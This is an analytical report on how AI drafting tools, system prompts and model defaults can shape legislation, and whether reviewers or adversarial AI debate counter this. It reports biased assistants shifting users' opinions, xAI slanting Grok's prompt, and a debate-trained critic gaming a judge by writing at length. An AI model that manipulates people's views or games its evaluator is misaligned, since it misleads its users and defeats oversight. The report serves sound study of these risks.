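Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, λ is 0.3, and the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 1. One round of edits raises the average expressed opinion to 0.46. After many rounds, people's own opinions settle at an average of about 0.51, so the population has moved from slightly against to slightly in favour.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with Gemma editing the posts of 60% of them. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. Because the opinions were simulated, this figure depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't measure how far actual people would move. Legislation could drift in a similar way if officials attach earlier AI-written ordinances to new prompts as precedents.

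### One line that reaches every user

A system prompt can counteract training. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the shift in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is the best-known case of a company doing this to a public product. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. xAI also told it to be "politically incorrect". The New York Times tested Grok repeatedly as these instructions changed. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's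 answers*. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the new instructions had not overridden all of its training.

The Times's results can't show which instruction mattered, because xAI changed several things that week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team blamed a 7 July update, which affected other code, for Grok's posting of Nazi references. Musk instead said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

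Tsirtsis and colleagues isolated a single instruction. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks Grok for background, using a published template with four guidelines. The researchers ran the template on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had GPT-5.4 classify the 1,170 claims Grok produced. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones.

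They then removed one guideline at a time. The only one that significantly increased this gap was an instruction for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views). Including it widened the gap by about 20 points (95% interval: 11 to 28), and without it there was no statistically significant gap. The audit covered only one topic and used a model as the judge, but it is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

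The guideline doesn't mention abortion. An agency could have the same kind of accident with its drafting tool. The agency might tell the tool to "keep burdens on business low" with food-safety rules in mind, and later find delivery firms exempted from a congestion charge.

### Documents the tool retrieves

Some tools search a database or the web before they write, so whoever runs the search can influence which laws and studies the model sees. The way a document is labelled may also affect how the model uses it. In one of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university's economic institute. The rating fell to 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same argument to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. It fell because the model treated it as implausible that an opponent would make the argument,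 though many people would find the argument more convincing coming from an opponent.

A search can also bring in the views of the company behind the model. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI then added a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis.

### Which instruction wins?

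AI companies publish rules for what a model should do when its instructions conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, sets out a formal ranking of instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes a looser ranking for Anthropic's models. OpenAI calls an agency that builds a drafting tool on such a model a "developer," while Anthropic calls it an "operator."

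| Source of the instruction | OpenAI's ranking | Anthropic's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The company that makes the model | Highest; nobody below can override its fixed rules | Most trusted, but Claude may refuse to do something it thinks is wrong |
| The agency that deploys the tool | Overrides the user | Usually overrides the user, but may not turn Claude against them |
| The prompter | Overrides the model's default behaviour | Can adjust Claude's behaviour within the agency's limits |
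| Retrieved or attached documents | No authority unless someone higher up grants it | Information, not commands |

Suppose a transport department's system prompt caps congestion charges at 6 euros and a junior official asks for 9. The model should normally keep to 6 under both rankings. Claude should also tell the official that it can't help with a higher charge, even if it can't say why.

A slant is harder to notice than a refusal. OpenAI's models should be objective by default on contested questions, but an agency can change that default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

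OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages organisations that deploy its models to do the same, but doesn't require it. Anthropic does not let operators deceive users in ways that damage users' interests. But Claude generally gives operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction could have a legitimate business reason, so it would probably accept a standing instruction to favour low charges.

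Models don't always follow these rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were simple and everyday, and Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The published rules are also incomplete, because Anthropic has more specific guidelines. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises the constitution for describing these guidelines only briefly and abstractly.

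### One draft or many

The rankings settle conflicts, but most choices in an ordinance involve no conflict because nobody has given an instruction about them. Compare a short prompt, "Draft an ordinance for a congestion charge", with one that adds "4 euros, weekdays from 7 to 10, no exemptions except ambulances". If the system prompt and the retrieved documents don't cover the subject, the choices divide like this:

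| Choice | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of the charge | Model's default | Prompter |
| Hours | Model's default | Prompter |
| Exemptions | Model's default | Prompter |
| Fines and appeals | Model's default | Model's default |
| How long the city keeps camera records | Model's default | Model's default |
| Who may raise the charge later | Model's default | Model's default |

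The prompter makes three of the choices themselves by writing the detailed prompt. They could make the others by adding more instructions, but only if they think of those choices.

AlgorithmWatch describes a possible case of a chatbot's default answer becoming national policy. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs whose odd figures led observers to work out the formula behind them. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, though they warned that it was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. But if an official asked such an open question, the most important choice came from the model, because it supplied the method for calculating the tariffs.

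A model's default can have a larger total effect than any one prompter because it applies to so many drafts. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar point when they compare Claude's decisions to policies and suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. Suppose the default raises the charge by 0.50 euros in each of 200 cities that use the short prompt, while a determined prompter in another city raises its charge by 4 euros. The default adds 100 euros in total, 25 times as much as the prompter, though no single city would notice much difference.

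The model's default is also harder to detect than a prompt. If the city keeps a log of prompts, anyone who reads it can see that the official asked for a high charge. But if charges normally vary between cities with a standard deviation of 2 euros, nobody could spot an extra 0.50 euros from the default in a single draft. Across 200 drafts, the average would have a standard error of about 0.14 euros, so the difference would stand out. An investigator would still need all the drafts and a good estimate of what the cities would have charged without the model. AlgorithmWatch likewise argues that reviewing one official's work can't reveal a skew that all officials share.

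The prompter has the most influence over prominent, contested terms that they care enough to specify. The model's defaults matter more when the prompt is short, as in the US Department of Transportation's demonstration with a few keywords, and in technical clauses that neither the prompter nor the reviewers think about. A council that amends every charge to the 5 euros its median member prefers removes the prompter's and the model's influence on the amount, but it probably leaves the rules on camera records as the model wrote them.

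A company's influence through defaults isn't always power in the sense used for the prompter, because the company may not have chosen the result. It seems unlikely that several companies all wanted their models to make posts less favourable to atheism. But a company can change a default deliberately, as xAI did, or revise the rules for all its models at once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That update could change the answers to questions like Peter Kyle's about why small businesses were adopting AI so slowly.

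### What an agency gains from its own system prompt

A system prompt lets the head of a department influence every draft without reading any of them. If it includes the instruction "list every type of vehicle the scheme exempts, with a reason", a hurried manager is much more likely to notice a definition that exempts half the city's vans. The agency could also require every draft to include a note on the existing rules and the strongest evidence against the proposal. This would reduce the prompter's ability to hide options, but an instruction to favour the minister's policy would transfer that ability to the minister's office.

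Redbox, a British government tool built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch. One sentence in its system prompt could have influenced all of them. The government was winding Redbox down by October, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. An agency that switches to a ready-made product may have less say over the system prompt.

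Staff can get around the system prompt by editing the draft by hand or using a different chatbot. AlgorithmWatch cites research showing that undocumented use of AI is already widespread in public administration. The company that made the model also influences the draft, unless the agency uses an open-weight model that it can retrain, such as Meta's Llama, which Switzerland's GovGPT runs on.

An elected minister has a good claim to set standing instructions for civil servants. But a minister may leave the wording to a small technical team or a contractor, who could then shape more legislation than any official using the tool.

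## Do the people who review a draft undo the prompter's choices?

Someone other than the prompter usually has to approve a draft. The head of the transport department can strike out a clause, and the council can vote the ordinance down. Who wrote the prompt matters mainly because reviewers don't always catch the places where a draft departs from what they want. Catching them takes time and knowledge, and the prompter often has more of both.

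### The right to decide and actual control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever is better informed. A superior can overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows much less about the options will usually approve what the subordinate suggests, as long as their aims aren't too far apart.

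In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first. The subordinate investigates and learns what each project would bring with probability e. The superior also investigates, and succeeds with probability E. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his. If neither does, they do nothing, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, and the superior can expect

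E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

minus the cost of her own investigation. B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

Suppose a manager has time to study 8 drafts a month, and the prompters who wrote them always know what they contain (so e is 1). If 10 drafts arrive, the prompters' choices prevail in 20% of them. If a language model increases the number of drafts to 40, that share rises to 80%, even though the manager works as hard as before and keeps every formal power.

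The manager may not mind, because she gets four times as many drafts, even though each is now worth 0.76B to her instead of 0.94B if α is 0.7. Aghion and Tirole found that the best-run organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded, because giving subordinates some control encourages them to take the initiative. But the extra drafts are a gain only if the manager wanted that many ordinances.

Urgency also shifts control towards the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and outside thesis examiners who see a document only once it is finished, and usually have to approve it because there is no time to do anything else. Staff who proofread machine-written rules under the US Department of Transportation's 30-day timetable would be in much the same position.

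In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no project. This assumption fits AI drafting badly, because an official who knows almost nothing about road charging can use a chatbot to submit 30 competent-looking pages. The manager approves them because she assumes the official understands the scheme, and the official may assume that she will check it. A clause on vans that came from the chatbot's defaults can then become law without either of them thinking about it.

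### Writing with a slanted assistant

Even a reviewer who reads every page may absorb the draft's point of view. The best-known evidence comes from people who wrote with a slanted assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had given a hidden instruction to argue for one side. A system prompt can slant a drafting tool in the same way.

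Participants with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so the effect was not just due to people accepting whatever appeared on the screen. The assistant had more influence on people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 to 1, it moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20.

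The participants' own opinions changed less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and a subject on which few people have fixed views, so these effects are probably larger than a typical drafting tool would produce. But in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues found that attitudes also shift on more contested questions. Their two experiments, with 2,582 people, covered topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according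 to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards made a meaningful difference.

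People's views may shift even when they exercise their own judgement throughout. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas an opinionated assistant offered them. This is agenda control on a small scale. A councillor who approves each clause of a draft on its merits may never consider the clauses the prompter left out.

### Approving a finished text

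Officials more often receive a complete draft than a stream of suggestions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how people edit complete drafts in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version for the participant, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

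Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written themselves. Readers who did not know where the paragraphs came from judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales of 0 to 100. Most participants had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

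The models mostly exaggerated opinions that people already held, although nobody had deliberately slanted the text. A prompter who mildly favours a congestion charge might therefore send the council a paper that sounds certain. Some participants may have left the text alone because it was good, and about half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own version did. Participants also had less at stake than a councillor, who has to defend the text in public.

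The researchers tried three remedies. Warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. The third remedy was to generate several versions and have a specially trained program pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of people who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. An agency that lets staff choose their own drafting tool may therefore end up with one that exaggerates.

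The effect on other readers is closer to what happens in a council. In a later experiment with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed the impression of the writer, and was not significant where the AI had changed that impression least.

People often keep their own judgment when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer 67% of the time. A reviewer who has already formed an opinion will probably keep it at least as often, which is a good reason to have reviewers write down what they want from an ordinance before they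 open the draft.

None of these participants was an official reviewing a bill. Officials know more about their subject and can consult lawyers, but they also read more than anyone can study closely. In the experiments on lives saved and lost, members of parliament were as open to framing as other citizens.

### What a small shift is worth in a vote

Under a closed rule, even a shift of a few points out of 100 in voters' opinions can matter, because the setter gains more than the opinions move. The figures below are this report's own calculation, which applies the setter formula to the congestion charge. The median member wants 5 euros and the existing charge is 2, so the highest charge that can pass is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 euros.

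| What the draft does | Fallback as members see it | Median member's ideal | Highest charge that passes under a closed rule | Charge if members can amend freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody's mind | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Makes the fallback look worse | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Moves the median member's ideal | 2 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.5 |

A prompter who wants a charge of 9 euros can get it by changing how members see the fallback or what the median member wants. Members might think of the fallback as 1 euro if they read in the draft's preamble that inflation has halved the value of the existing charge. Or the median member might decide, after reading the draft's account of the city's air, that 5.50 euros would be better than 5. Raising the median member's ideal by one euro increases the charge the prompter can get by twice as much as lowering the perceived fallback by one euro, because a member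 who wants a higher charge is both more willing to go up and less content with the fallback.

If the claim about inflation is false, the median member ends up worse off than if the council had done nothing, because a charge of 9 is 4 euros from the member's ideal and the existing charge is only 3 euros away. This can't happen in the original setter model, where voters know the fallback and reject anything worse. Oregon's voters made this kind of mistake when they overlooked the state aid their schools would receive after a no vote.

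A false fallback can also help a prompter who wants a low charge. With the charge at 2 euros, the council will not vote to cut it to 1. But if the draft wrongly convinces members that the existing charge is about to lapse, they will accept 1 euro as better than no charge.

If members can amend the draft freely, the prompter gains nothing by misdescribing the fallback. But amendment does not undo a change in what members want. If the draft has moved the median member's preferred charge to 5.50, the amended charge will be 5.50.

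The experiments suggest that shifts of this size are possible. If 0 to 100 on an opinion scale corresponded to 0 to 10 euros, the 2.9-point difference found by Röttger and colleagues would move the median member by about 0.30 euros and the limit by about 0.60. The half-point shift in the Cornell experiments would move the median by 1.25 euros and the limit by 2.50. These are only rough guides, because support for a proposal isn't measured in euros. The draft also has to persuade members near the middle, since persuading someone who already wanted 8 euros would gain the prompter nothing.

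A clerk can easily check the fallback by looking up the existing charge and its expiry date, and can put both at the top of the draft. It is much harder to tell whether a member now wants 5.50 because the draft gave good reasons or because it left out the reasons against that figure.

### The lawyers who check House bills

In the US House of Representatives, the Office of the Legislative Counsel does much of the checking. Its nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. According to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), the office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, almost three times the 10,564 that members introduced, along with 21,484 amendments. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled about 380 texts a year, or roughly one and a half per working day.

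Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* that the number of attorneys has since grown to 78. But 58% have served less than ten years, compared with 40% in 2018. Most of that change comes from hiring, because the percentages imply that the number of attorneys with at least ten years' service rose slightly, from about 28 to about 33. But the number of bills introduced rose by 43% between the 2017–18 and 2023–24 Congresses, so the experienced attorneys have more to review and more junior colleagues to train.

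In August 2026, Politico reported that AI was adding to this work. Stan quotes its claim that the office spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would drafting from scratch. The claim comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office on AI, and nobody has published timings. Some of the AI-drafted text comes from outside Congress. A staffer told Politico that people and organisations were going to Claude or ChatGPT for legislative text, according to Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying*.

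Requests to the office had already risen 72%, from 3,271 to 5,623, in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Burke did not attribute the increase to AI, and requests had been rising for years.

These complaints concern legal quality, not political slant. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI would miss nuances such as whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The lawyers can fix such errors without undoing the prompter's policy choices, because their job is to express a member's policy clearly, whatever they think of it.

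Choosing a legal form can also mean choosing a policy, though. A $1,000 tax deduction saves $370 for someone taxed at 37% and $120 for someone taxed at 12%, while a $1,000 grant could pay both the same amount. A lawyer who asks which one the member intended may find that nobody had decided, but lawyers have less time to ask when they are busy correcting invented cross-references.

Members can also skip the legal check. To reduce its backlog, the office has created a "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and want no legal review. A bill that takes this route can look the same as one that the lawyers have examined. It must still pass committee, where other members may catch its faults, but aides have begun to use AI there too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee has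 also used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions for them. If the aides who draft a bill and the aides who question it rely on similar models, both may overlook the same things.

### What human drafters used to do

TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the US House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members might first discuss a policy in general terms, with no bill in front of them. Hussey then grilled their staff about the choices they had made, the consequences and other ways to reach the same goal before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote the law. For a congestion charge, he would probably have asked whether a van counts as a car before anyone wrote a definition.

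This practice ended because of changes in the mid-1990s, not because of AI. The House's tax committee began to require legislative language before it considered a proposal, and outside groups supplied more of the drafts. The older system also had the problem that Aghion and Tirole describe. A member who could not follow the tax code had to trust Hussey, which gave him a good deal of real authority. His advantage over a chatbot was that he knew the law, had no stake in most of the bills, and would still be there if a bill went wrong.

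Before AI-assisted drafting, people with a stake in a bill also supplied finished drafts. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 newspaper investigation, took its name from the copying of lobbyists' model bills. A legislator who copied an industry's bill had no more control over its clauses than one who now accepts a chatbot's first answer, and arguably less, since the industry had chosen every clause to suit itself.

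If the same paragraphs turn up in bills in several states, a reporter can compare the texts and work out where they came from, but a lobbyist can remove the matching wording in minutes by asking an AI to write the policy afresh for each state. Model bills also used to require lawyers, which favoured groups that could afford them. A 2024 essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, suggested that AI could strengthen outside interests while Congress stagnates, or could help level the playing field. AI drafting probably helps small groups write bills more than it helps Congress check them.

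The loss of human witnesses may matter more. An official who wanted a slanted rule once had to explain it to a drafter, who could object, ask for the instruction in writing or tell a reporter. The public learned of the Department of Transportation's plan because staff members talked to ProPublica. An official who prompts a model alone may be the only person who knows the instructions. Drafters were never a very reliable safeguard, since most did as they were told and few leaked, but they made the most blatant instructions risky.

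Reviewers may also get worse at their job. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn how to write laws. Burke's office has traditionally taught congressional staff to understand legislation by drafting it with them, but he told Congress in 2025 that the workload left too little time for this. An aide who has never defined "vehicle" in a bill is less likely to notice when a definition exempts half the city's vans. But Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania told NPR that human drafters have biases and limitations too, and that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

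TaxProf Blog suggests that Congress could recover some of what it has lost by using AI in a back-and-forth process rather than as the only step between an idea and a bill. An aide could tell a model to ask about goals, consequences and alternatives before drafting, and attach the answers to the draft for reviewers. Hussey's questions were hard to avoid because tax bills went through his office, but an aide in a hurry can delete the instruction and ask for the bill.

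## Does it help to set opposing prompts against each other?

An aide can delete an instruction to consider alternatives without leaving a trace, but it is harder to remove an opponent. Adversarial prompting means instructing a model to argue against a draft or write a rival one. People do this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an official wants a congestion charge of 9 euros. First, the official can ask the model to criticise its own draft. Second, the official can ask it to play a van driver and a shopkeeper who object to the draft. Third, a councillor who wants a charge of 1 euro can write a separate prompt.

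| Arrangement | Who chooses the critics | Who can ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism | The prompter | The prompter |
| Simulated opponents | The prompter, by describing them | The prompter |
| Rival prompt | The opponent | Only the reviewers |

Opposing prompts take control away from the prompter only when a rival writes one of them. Asking the model to criticize its own draft or simulate opponents can still improve the draft, but the improvements will serve the prompter's aims.

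### Critics the prompter chooses

Models can argue against their own drafts. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models told to argue for one side of a question did so faithfully, whatever their default position. When a user instead asked for help with a decision, the models followed the user's preference less and stayed closer to their own. An official who wants real criticism is therefore better off asking for the strongest case against the draft than for the model's opinion of it.

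The official then decides what to do with the answer. A conscientious official might learn from it that the definition of "vehicle" exempts half the city's vans and correct the definition, but one who cares only about getting 9 euros can use the same criticism to prepare replies and never show it to the council.

*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a test of simulated opponents. The prompts set out a policy's objectives, its resource limits and a cast of virtual stakeholders, who assessed a proposal against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model accepted the changes that helped the proposal meet the requirements better overall, revised it and put it to the stakeholders again. In a very small pilot on reducing violent crime, RAND judged the resulting draft much more detailed and closer to the evidence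 than the answer to a plain request. It recommends using such drafts only to start a discussion.

The paper behind the pilot, RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), calls this approximately optimising the policy. But the best policy depends on which stakeholders the prompter includes. If five stakeholders want congestion charges of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 euros, and the model looks for the charge with the smallest total distance from those figures, it will choose 5. If the prompter leaves out the two who want the lowest charges, it will choose 8, and the paper that reaches the council can truthfully list three stakeholders as reviewers of the draft.

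Simulated stakeholders are more useful as a check when the reviewers run them. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested a tool that transcribed a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and added simulated comments from absent stakeholders. Participants and facilitators found that it raised points they had not considered, though some of its comments were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. Because everyone in the room could hear the comments, no single drafter could suppress them. A council clerk could use a similar tool to review a finished ordinance, but the clerk would then choose which stakeholders to simulate.

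### When competing frames cancel out

A rival prompt is useful only if reviewers who see both sides are harder to sway than reviewers who see one. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested this by asking adults and students about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had other people rate possible arguments to separate strong frames from weak ones. For the growth plan, the strong frames were protecting open space (in favour) and economic costs (against). The weak ones were building a sense of community (in favour) and doubts about voters' competence to decide the matter (against). Participants read one frame or a mixture, and a control group read none.

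A strong frame alone moved opinions. Two opposing strong frames largely cancelled out, leaving opinions close to the control group's. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinions moved towards the strong one, and the weak frame sometimes backfired. Repetition mattered less than quality. An opponent who can write only a weak reply may therefore do little good, however often they repeat it.

A later meta-analysis of 138 political framing experiments, *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022), supports the main result. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but only small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed.

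Even if opposing arguments cancel out, the council may be no closer to the truth. If a charge really would clean the city's air, a misleading argument against it could cancel out an equally strong true one.

### Do debates help judges find the right answer?

Researchers study whether AI debate brings judges closer to the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In the paper's first experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit was in an image, revealing one pixel at a time. A judge that saw only six pixels was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

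*Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between language models. The debaters could read and quote from a story that the judge could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. Much of this gain may have come from the quotations, because debate helps less when the judge can read the text too. In a study by Kenton and colleagues the same year, judges who had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than alone.

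The newer experiments resemble a council's position more closely, because the judges start with opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

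A council that receives one slanted draft is more like the participants who heard a single adviser than those who heard a debate. Among participants with mainstream views who began with the right answer, 61% abandoned it when a single adviser argued for the wrong one, compared with about 13% in the debates, where one side also argued for the wrong answer. For sceptical participants, the advantage of debate over the single adviser was small enough that it could be due to chance.

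*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific topics, with one model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing both sides. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. But there were only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would be right half the time, and these people were still not reliable judges after the debate.

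An agency should be careful about having another model read the debate to save time. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved coding and logic problems, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible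 that a critic adds little to a council's deliberations if it knows no more than the councillors, and that even an expert critic adds little if nobody checks its claims.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. A council may therefore not need a long exchange.

Critics can also win for bad reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems and attack its own solutions before a weaker AI judge. The model reached about 75% accuracy with the critic and 73% without it, and the judge stayed reliable for longer with the critic. But in early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every time because it wrote at length and the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150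 words solved the problem but made the criticism less nuanced.

### Disputes over values

All these experiments used questions with known correct answers, but a council choosing between charges of 9 euros and 1 euro has no such answer, because neither figure is true or false. Even if lies are harder to defend than to expose, that is no reason to expect the better policy to win.

A debate could still help councillors answer the factual questions in the dispute, such as whether a charge of 9 euros would cut traffic by a fifth or whether the law caps charges at 8 euros, but not the question of how much a commuter's money matters compared with a resident's health.

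Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on 145 moral and other contested questions, with an AI judge. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. This suggests the judge's own leaning decided many debates, although some positions may have been easier to defend. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker.

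The models argued more persuasively for positions they already leaned towards. But a second AI judge, which compared single arguments, rated those against a model's leaning as clearer and more relevant, so it is hard to say which side gets the better text. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a similar imbalance with people. In spoken conversations about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, the model changed more minds when it argued for "not far enough" than when it argued for "too far", where it often hedged or changed the subject. One model writing for both parties may therefore serve one of them better, even if it follows both sets of instructions.

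Researchers have no correct answers to check decisions against, so they need another way to tell whether opposing drafts improve them. They could use Lupia's test, which asks whether people choose what they would have chosen with full information. A trial could give some councillors one draft and others two opposing drafts, and have them all vote. Everyone would then spend a day with independent experts and vote again. If the councillors who had read two drafts changed their votes less often, the second draft would have helped.

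### Two prompts and two drafts

*A model of expertise* (2001) also offers a theoretical case for hearing from opponents. It studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn, both better informed than the decision maker and both with an interest in the outcome. Consulting the second expert never helps if the two are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, letting them rebut each other can bring out everything they know.

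A council could apply this to the congestion charge. The clerk gives the official who wants 9 euros and the councillor who wants 1 the same traffic data, deadline and language model. They write their prompts separately, and the model drafts an ordinance from each. Each then annotates the other's draft in no more than, say, 1,000 words. They do this at the same time, so that neither gets the last word. Every note has to cite a clause, as in "section 4 exempts vans under 3.5 tonnes, which is half the vans in the city", so that a reviewer can check it. The councillors receive both drafts, half of them with one on top and half with the other.

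The effect depends on whether the council can vote for the second draft or only read it. In one example, the existing charge is 2 euros and the council votes under a closed rule. If the official's draft persuades the median member to want a charge of 5.50 euros instead of 5, the official can get 9 euros. If reading the councillor's draft and notes cancels that persuasion, the official can get only 8.

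Now suppose the council first votes between the two drafts, then puts the winner against the existing charge. The median member will choose whichever draft is closer to 5:

| Charge in the official's draft (euros) | The councillor can win with any charge |
|---|---|
| 8 | Above 2 and below 8 |
| 7 | Above 3 and below 7 |
| 6 | Above 4 and below 6 |
| 5 | None |

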